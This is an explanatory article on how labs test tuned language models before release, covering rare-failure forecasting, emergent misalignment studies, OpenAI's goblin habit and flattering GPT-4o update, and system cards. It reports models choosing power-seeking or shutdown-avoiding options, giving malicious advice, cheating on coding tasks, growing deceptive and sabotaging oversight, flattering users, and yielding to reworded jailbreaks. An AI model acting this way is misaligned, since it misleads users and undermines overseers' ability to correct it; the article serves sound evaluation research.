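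The forecasts' average error was a factor of about 50, calculated on a logarithmic scale. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of roughly 3,000 or more, calculated the same way. The slope of a line fitted to ten points can easily shift, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the evaluation.

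Small risks add up over many prompts. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk for up to 500,000 prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the baseline.

In most of the misuse tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, though a model could word the same information in many other ways. To check this shortcut, they ran a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling complete responses and searching them for a keyword that indicated the harmful information. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would produce the information in more than half of the responses to it.

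They also tested harmless-looking inputs by generating 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. They forecast how likely the model was to choose such an option under the worst system prompt, and were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. This test is closer to what a lab needs to know about developers' apps, although a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it isn't limited to those options.

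Jones and colleagues expect their method to work for billions of prompts, but they checked it only up to about a thousand times the number of prompts they had tested. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### Making a rare response common

Estimating a small elicitation probability takes many samples, and a lab has to do it for every test prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models and showed that a single response to each request can miss harmful behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from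 0.3% to 17.9%.

A grading model made these judgements, and with 10,000 responses per request, its errors could have produced much of the increase. A false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one response for 63% of the requests. The grader's rate was probably lower, since it flagged no responses for 82% of the requests to Olmo. If its false alarms were spread evenly, that would imply a rate of about 1 in 50,000 or lower.

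Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid sampling 10,000 responses every time. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, which makes harmful responses more common. They then sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful response by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

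For example, suppose that the original model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Out of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 0.0001. If the lab had drawn 500 samples from the original model instead, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful responses.

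The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Its advantage over direct sampling is greater for rarer behaviour. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, on 20 leading questions for each.

The method relies on the unsafe version misbehaving in the same ways as the original. If the original fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, a few hundred samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, which cannot confirm rates much lower than 1 in 10,000. Their lowest estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, could not be checked this way. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.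 A lab has these for its own models, but outsiders usually do not.

Each estimate applies to one prompt in one wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round refusals. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst wording. A lab therefore needs estimates for many prompts before it can say anything about a release.

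Angell and colleagues also took this step. They used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had some wordings in each group. They therefore tested whether a lab can predict responses to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting responses to new kinds of request.

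### Approaching a rare event in steps

Eshra and colleagues used a different method, RareTrap, which searches among prompts and needs no access to the model's weights. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model produces responses of 6,000 tokens or more. The tester runs 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that get the longest responses. The shortest of these 100 responses sets a threshold that 10% of random prompts reach. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts, keeping a change only if the response still reaches the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new responses sets a second threshold, which about 1% of random prompts would reach. The tester repeats this until enough responses reach 6,000 tokens.

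With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its medium reasoning setting, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. In the last group of prompts, 23.3% led to responses of 6,000 tokens or more. The estimated probability of a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. This estimate took 3,700 prompts. Drawing that many directly would have produced about one such response on average. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts, and estimating this took 1,900 prompts. When the behaviour was common, 200 prompts were enough.

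The method works only for behaviour that varies by degree, so that each group of prompts can get closer to the target than the one before. Response length varies this way, and a program can measure it exactly. To use the method for flattery, a lab would need a grader that reliably tells slight flattery from moderate flattery, even in responses nobody would call bad.

The probabilities also refer to an unusual set of prompts, which Eshra and colleagues generated by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. Qwen3.8-27B fell into extreme repetition on 5% of the prompts made with one smaller model and 0.09% of those made with another. They caution that their figures do not estimate how often anything happens in real use. A lab could still compare an old and a new version on the same set of prompts.

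### Do the tested prompts match real use?

Each of these methods gives a probability for prompts drawn from a particular distribution. To apply that probability to a release, a lab has to assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as its test prompts. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition for ordinary software and observed that an operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another because people used it differently.

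A small change in what people ask can greatly increase a model's failure rate. Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes a model fail one time in ten, but only one prompt in 10 million is of that kind. The overall failure rate is one in 100 million, and a lab that runs 30 million tests will most likely see no failures. The lab concludes, correctly, that the rate is below one in 10 million. Then somebody posts a prompt of this kind on a forum, and such prompts rise to one in 10,000. The failure rate is now one in 100,000, a thousand times higher than before and a hundred times the lab's limit, although the model has not changed. At 100 million responses a day, the model now fails 1,000 times a day.

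A lab can deal with gradual changes by testing on recent conversations, as deployment simulation does. People who adapt to the model are harder to deal with. When the model refuses a request, a determined user rewords it and tries again, so each prompt depends on the response to the last one. In 50 attempts, such a user may find a prompt that is much more effective at producing unwanted behaviour than any of 100,000 randomly drawn prompts.

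The rewordings that Angell and colleagues collected suggest how much rewording a request can change the chance of a harmful response. Someone who kept sending Phi-4 the original request, which had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, would need about 3 million attempts to have a 95% chance of getting one. With the most effective of the 25 rewordings, they would need about 15, even though the model that generated the rewordings was not being used to search for weaknesses.

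Automated red teaming can look for such prompts before release, refining them over many attempts. Jones and colleagues point out that this search may find failures so rare that no user would ever meet them, or miss common ones because it tried the wrong prompts. They also suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic. The lab could then update the forecast as users change what they ask, but only after releasing the new version.

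## Why does a small change in training alter behaviour it was not meant to touch?

A model uses the same set of weights to produce all its answers, with no separate part for each topic or tone, so a reward that a lab gives in one kind of conversation can change the answers in others. The lab therefore can't test only the behaviours it meant to change in the new version and rely on its old results for everything else.

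### How a reward spreads

A toy model might decide how strongly to favour the word "goblin" by adding up points for each feature of a prompt. Suppose one prompt has two features, a science question and an instruction to be playful. During training, the model mentions a goblin in its answer, and the answer earns a high score. Training then raises the points for both features, say by half a point each, because both were present. "Goblin" gains a full point in playful science chats, but it also gains half a point in ordinary science chats, where nobody rewarded it.

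Training can undo this if it includes ordinary science questions where answers with goblins score lower. With enough examples of both kinds, the points for "science question" fall back to zero and those for "playful" rise to one. But a lab will add such examples on purpose only if it expects the problem.

Language models have billions of weights and form their own features in training, so nobody can list in advance which prompts rely on the same features. A lab that rewards a new style in one product therefore has to retest its other products, even if it made no deliberate changes to them.

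### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

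Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

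The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. The company therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In the toy model, this would happen if training had raised the points for "science question" and left those for "playful" unchanged.

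OpenAI takes some of its training examples from existing models' answers, which probably strengthened the habit. If high-scoring answers that mention goblins end up among those examples, the next model becomes more likely to write the word, and its answers may in turn become examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

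OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as telling the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The public found the instruction first. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared twice in a prompt OpenAI had posted on GitHub earlier the same week.

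OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparisons. The company does not describe retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would show how much of the habit came from the reward. GPT-5.5 may have acquired the habit from the reward, from the reused answers or from both.

### Could a test have caught it before release?

An evaluation of correctness would not have detected the goblins, because an answer that mentions a goblin can still be correct. OpenAI notes that no evaluation score fell sharply and no training metric rose sharply.

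Counting words would have revealed the change. A lab can give the old and new versions the same prompts and have a program list the words whose use rose most, with no need for a grader. Suppose the old version wrote "goblin" in one response out of 10,000 (an invented figure). In 10,000 responses from each version, the lab would expect one goblin from the old version and about three from the new one, which nobody would notice. In a million responses from each, it would expect 100 and 275, a difference far too large to be chance. At a cent per response, the larger test would cost $20,000.

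The lab could use far fewer responses by testing each personality separately, because a random sample of 10,000 conversations would include only about 250 that use Nerdy.

But somebody then has to read the list and decide which changes matter. Many words become more or less common after any update, often for good reasons. OpenAI saw the 175% figure in November and let it pass, so it might well have done the same before release. It would have been more useful to check the reward itself for words that raised an answer's score for no good reason. OpenAI did this only after it knew which words to look for. It could have run the same comparison for every common word before it used the reward, and the words for the creatures would probably have ranked near the top.

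### From insecure code to malicious answers

Harmful habits can also spread beyond the task a model was trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, which means they trained them further on example answers. They used 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

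*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the answers contained secure code, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The educational examples also contained flawed code, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples harms a user who asked for ordinary help.

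Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They asked it eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. After training on insecure code, 4.01% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.08% before. Training on secure code also raised the rate, to 1.34%. The rate was 25.29% after training on bad legal advice, compared with 0.33% after good legal advice. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

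Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same pattern in GPT-4o, as reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated sets of correct and incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and tuned models on them. They then gave each tuned model 44 prompts and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misbehaviour, and no set of correct answers did. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

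Labs also tune models by reward, so Wang and colleagues tested that too. They had a grader reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in four areas. Misbehaviour spread again, although a reward gives the model far less information than a full example answer.

Some bad examples may get into a lab's training data by accident. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples to see how many bad ones it takes to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. With health advice, this happened when 25% of the examples were wrong. With code, mild misbehaviour appeared when 75% were insecure. They also trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, which is closer to what might happen in ordinary tuning. A lab that tested this model only on the 44 prompts would have found no misbehaviour, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

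### Can the training data predict the spread?

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal calculations into features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they narrowed the search to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest was usually active on text in which morally dubious characters speak, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model began to misbehave, and when they weakened it in the tuned models, misbehaviour declined.

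They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it is first trained on. Training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate the unpleasant characters who would give such advice, including the rest of their behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

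Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, as in the toy model, and that a lab can predict before training starts where it will appear. They ran the training examples and 822 test prompts through the original model, recorded its internal activity for each, and measured how far the activity for each test prompt was from the average for the training examples. After the harmful training, misbehaviour was worst on the closest prompts and decreased with distance. The average correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, where −1 would mean that misbehaviour always fell as distance grew. For the models without harmful training, it was −0.07.

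These correlations make the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts, and they reported the result from the best layer of each model. Still, the correlation held across many layers.

They also found that changing the format of the examples but not the content reduced misbehaviour by 52.5% on average across the datasets. In one case they rewrote medical advice as computer code, so that a question about donating blood became a request for a function that checks who may donate. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, its misbehaviour did not fade with distance, which suggests that harmful training does something other than switch on a persona.

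Both explanations may be partly right. Wang and colleagues showed that changing the persona feature changes behaviour, whereas a correlation with distance does not establish a cause. But a single evil persona would not explain why the format matters so much, or why misbehaviour is worse on some prompts than others.

A lab could use distance to choose which prompts to test first, before it has trained anything, and the persona feature as an early warning afterwards. In the mixing experiments, the feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the score on the 44 prompts was still 0%. However, Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, whereas a lab would have had no reason to watch a feature for goblins.

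### When changes combine

An update usually contains several changes, and their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, the frank answer scored 0.82 and the flattering one 0.66. Suppose a lab makes two changes to its rewards, each of which adds 0.1 to the score of flattering answers. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, 0.82 to 0.76, but both together put the flattering answer ahead, 0.86 to 0.82. A lab that tested the changes separately might see no problem in either.

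With ten candidate changes, each either included or left out, there are 2¹⁰ or 1,024 possible versions of a model. A lab that tries each change separately and then combines all ten trains only 11 of them. OpenAI tried changes separately and then combined them in the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. If each included change can also have one of three strengths, there are more than a million possible versions.

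Combinatorial testing would help here. Six well-chosen versions are enough to cover all four combinations of every pair of the ten changes: both included, both left out, and each without the other. But each version requires a training run and a full set of evaluations. When a version shows a problem, the lab still has to work out which of its changes are responsible, and some problems may appear only when three or more changes are combined.

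The effect of a dataset can also depend on unintended features of the data used before it, such as the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The first phase caused emergent misalignment. A few dozen good examples largely removed it, and the second round of bad advice hardly brought it back, as if the model had become resistant. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice caused misalignment again.

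They also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that the effect and its apparent cure were sensitive to superficial features of the data, which is a reason for caution about the original finding. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment from GPT-4o. A lab should not assume that such a brief correction will last through later training.

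### Counting the answers an update breaks

Average scores hide many of these side effects. If an update corrects 150 answers and breaks 85 others, the score goes up, and someone who reads only the average will not learn about the 85 new errors.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, put the same questions to the old and new versions of small open models, with random sampling switched off, and counted how many answers went from right to wrong. The table gives their results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test of knowledge. Changes in score are in percentage points.

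| Update | GSM8K: change in score | GSM8K: right answers lost | MMLU-Pro: change in score | MMLU-Pro: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (23.6%) | +1.8 | 234 of 826 (28.3%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27.4%) |
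| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |

Every update improved the maths score but also made some right answers wrong. The size of the gain was a poor guide to the number of losses. Gemma gained 35.6 points and lost 4.9% of its right answers, while Mistral gained about a third as much and lost 23.6%. On MMLU-Pro, more than a quarter of Llama's right answers became wrong, but its score hardly changed because a similar number of wrong answers became right.

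When an update turns a right answer into a wrong one, users who relied on that answer lose it, but the model has not necessarily lost knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, the models had to choose an option without working through the problem, and the old versions got fewer than half the questions right. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses. Others may have depended on the wording of the prompt, as in the study by Hua and colleagues, so an update may change an answer that was never stable.

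The updates in the table are also larger than most tuning updates. Some replaced one generation of models with the next, and all the models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so the percentages do not show how much a typical ChatGPT update breaks. OpenAI could measure that by running both versions on the same questions, and could publish the losses next to the average.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break. The new version's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, but it was less reliable on code and harder maths, and no measure worked on every kind of task. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, judging risk by how far the two versions differed. This clearly raised the overall score in only one trial, by 1.8 points. The gains were limited because the old model got some of these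 questions wrong when the new one had them right.

### What keeps a change local?

Most tuning leaves most behaviour unchanged. Qwen3 correctly answered more than 97% of the maths questions that its predecessor had got right. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on correct answers caused no broad misbehaviour, and even after training on insecure code, about 96% of the answers that Kaczér and colleagues graded were not misaligned. But a change that looks local may also have affected behaviour that nobody tested. For example, a test for malicious answers would not have counted mentions of goblins.

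Labs can also limit the spread during training, for example by penalising the new version for drifting away from the old one. The usual measure of drift, KL divergence, compares the two versions' probabilities for the next token. Suppose the old version names Canberra as Australia's capital with a probability of 97% and Sydney with 3%. If the new version's probabilities are 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.05. If they are 50% each, it is about 1.1. Training therefore makes large changes only where the gain from the new examples outweighs the penalty.

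Another method is to mix in ordinary examples from many areas, like the science questions in the toy model. Kaczér and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with four sets of harmful examples. They also tried mixing in examples selected because models with emergent misalignment assigned them much lower probability than a normal model did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

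| Harmful examples | No defence | Drift penalty | 5% random ordinary examples | 5% chosen ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 2.33 | 0.79 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 4.42 | 1.48 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.38 | 1.26 |

The chosen examples cut misalignment by 94% on average, but the remaining rates were several times higher than the model's 0.08% rate before tuning.

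The drift penalty can also stop the model from learning what the lab wants to teach it. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which symbols such as "+" and "×" swap meanings. After ordinary training, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems at the three harder levels, but with the penalty it solved at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so its effect probably depends on how much the new behaviour differs from the old. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the misbehaviour returned after a little more training without the penalty.

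Mixing in examples did not have this drawback, and the model learned the algebra about as well as before. But examples protect only the behaviour they cover, and they pass on any habits they contain. Kaczér and colleagues could choose good examples because they already had models that misbehaved in the way they wanted to prevent. OpenAI's examples for GPT-5.5 contained the goblins, so adding more of them would have reinforced the habit.

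## What do labs test before they ship a tuned version?

Before releasing a tuned version, a lab runs automated tests on it, asks its own experts to try it, and may give it to a small number of users. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update that flattered people, OpenAI described how each of these checks had gone. Some of its testers had sensed that something was wrong, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial had liked it.

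### The review OpenAI described in May 2025

The review began with offline evaluations, which OpenAI runs before any user sees the model. OpenAI says they covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and that it treated the scores as a rough guide to how useful people would find the model. A lab can easily repeat such tests on every candidate, so they are good at detecting changes in what it already measures, but they miss behaviour it has not thought to measure.

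Employees who design model behaviour then spent a lot of time talking to the model, in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Someone who knows the old version well may notice that the new one seems odd before anybody has written a test for it. But people read slowly, and if a tester reads 300 answers and finds nothing wrong, a problem could still affect 1% of answers, according to the rule of three.

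OpenAI ran safety evaluations to check whether the model met the company's bar for release. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It measured deception and hallucination (stating invented facts) mainly to track progress from one model to the next, and a bad score on these did not usually delay a release.

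OpenAI ran two more checks on frontier models, the labs' term for models that might be among the most capable in existence. It tested whether they could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and it had employees and outsiders red-team them. It also red-teamed products that brought new kinds of risk. A change to an existing model's personality would not obviously call for either check.

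Last, OpenAI ran a small A/B test. It gave the candidate to a few users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used the product. This was the only check that involved real users with their own problems, but it measured only what they liked on average. Suppose the share of thumbs-up ratings starts at 70% in all conversations, then rises to 72% in most of them but falls to 50% in the 2% where someone is making a serious decision. The overall share still rises, to about 71.6%.

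### How the flattering update got through

The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback and of ChatGPT's memory, and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

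The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch would not have helped much either, because they focused on malicious users.

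The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem. Some told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly named sycophancy, even though the company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence that the update was good, because OpenAI had partly trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge it. A model that had learnt to win approval by flattering people would do well in both training and the test.

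OpenAI then chose the numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. The mistake is clearer in hindsight than it would have been at the time. A new version often feels odd to people who are used to the old one, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers had given similar warnings about updates that turned out well. If they did so for half of all updates, stopping whenever they were uneasy would block many good ones.

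OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. As well as flattering users, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a few days of public use exposed the model to far more conversations than any review could have.

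OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its review, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It would also treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

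### An OpenAI update in August 2026

Fifteen months later, OpenAI released the tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat. Its system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), lists many more tests than OpenAI described in 2025. The table shows the main ones. Unless noted otherwise, they compare the new version with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced.

| What OpenAI tested | Prompts or tasks | Result for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol |
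|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, using hard cases from real use | Not stated | No significant difference, except for gore and sexual content |
| Disallowed content for users under 18 | Not stated | No significant difference |
| Disallowed requests that include images | Not stated | No significant difference |
| Simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | Not stated | Significantly worse on self-harm, otherwise similar |
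| Jailbreaks over several turns | Not stated | Similar to recent models |
| Instructions hidden in text that a tool returns | Not stated | Similar |
| Factual errors, on three sets of prompts | Not stated | About 60% fewer |
| Health questions from clinicians | Not stated | 54.0, up from 38.4 |
| Practical knowledge of biology (four tests) | 350, 108, 60 and 156 | Above OpenAI's warning level on three |
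| Design of proteins and DNA (two tests) | 492 and 550 | Below the warning level on both |
| Hacking challenges | 63 | 97% solved |
| Breaking into web applications | 34 | Above the warning level |
| Attacks on a simulated network | 12 | 10 completed |

OpenAI states the number of tasks for its tests of dangerous abilities, but not for its tests of everyday behaviour. Without that number, readers cannot tell how large a regression could go undetected when the reported result is "no significant difference". Suppose the old version answers 90% of the prompts in some category acceptably and the new version answers 86% acceptably, so the new version fails 40% more often. With 200 prompts for each version, that difference would usually not be statistically significant, but with 5,000 it almost certainly would be.

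The card also does not state the languages of the prompts or the number of turns in the simulated conversations, and it names no outside group that tested the August version. It describes behaviour only at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those. Paying users can choose how much effort the model puts into an answer, but the card has no safety scores for the higher settings. OpenAI tested for dangerous abilities at maximum effort, to find out the most the model could do.

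### Tests made from old failures

OpenAI built its tests of disallowed content and mental health around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, so that the tests would be hard enough. It warns that the error rates therefore do not represent ordinary use. These tests work well for checking whether a new version has improved on known weaknesses, but they are poor at finding regressions because they contain relatively few prompts that the old version handled well.

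If Meta had tested Llama 3.1 only on questions that Llama 3 got wrong, it would have counted all of the new version's gains but none of the losses that Sheng and Lu found. OpenAI's tests are less one-sided because they draw on the failures of several models and the previous version passes many of the prompts. Still, a lab looking for regressions would also need prompts that the old version handled well. A random sample of recent conversations would contain mostly such prompts.

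One of the three sets of prompts used to test for factual errors has a similar bias because it consists of conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. A new version with different weak spots would tend to do better on these prompts even if it made just as many mistakes overall. The other two sets have less of this bias because one represents fact-heavy conversations and the other consists of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer errors on all three sets, so the improvement is probably real.

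Scores can also depend on how a lab adjusts them. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something graders reward. To offset this, OpenAI adds points for answers shorter than 2,000 characters and subtracts points for longer ones. With this adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 51.4. Without it, they scored 52.1 and 50.9, so two thirds of the 3.6-point gain came from the new version's shorter answers. Rewarding brevity is reasonable, but someone told only that the model has improved at health questions may expect better medical advice.

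### When two checks disagree

The self-harm result is the most worrying in the table. OpenAI had a model play users in long, deliberately difficult conversations and checked every answer. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the company's self-harm policy more often than its predecessor, and the difference was statistically significant. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm in a trial with real users. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the two results differed.

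This looks a lot like April 2025, when a trial with users gave good results and another check did not. OpenAI had since promised that it would be willing to block a launch in such a case. But the 2025 trial measured whether people liked the answers, while in 2026 OpenAI looked for bad ones, which is much better evidence.

The strength of the trial's evidence depends on its size, which OpenAI does not give. Suppose the old version handles self-harm badly in 1 response in 10,000, and the new version does so twice as often. In a trial with 100,000 responses from each version, the company would expect about 10 bad responses from the old version and 20 from the new one. Chance can easily hide a difference of that size, and the trial would miss the doubling about half the time. The simulated conversations were far more likely to detect it because they concentrate on the situations where such failures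 occur, but a simulated user may behave in ways that real people rarely do. Both results count as evidence, and OpenAI could have helped readers weigh them by publishing the size of the trial.

The card contains no sycophancy results, though OpenAI had said in 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The company may well have run such tests without publishing them. Users who remember the GPT-4o update could not tell from the card whether the new version flatters them more.

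### What other system cards cover

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, describes it as markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The card also reports that the opposite fault, "wet blanket" answers that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. Measuring both is a good idea because a lab that trains a model to flatter less can easily go too far, and an overly harsh model would look like an improvement on a test that measures only flattery.

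Cards for flagship models cover much more than the August card does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 20 pages on alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers and users intend, while the August card has no alignment section. OpenAI tested whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, whether it deceives users about its coding work, and how it behaves in realistic workplaces. It also used deployment simulation, in which the model responds to past conversations. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent group, ran their own tests.

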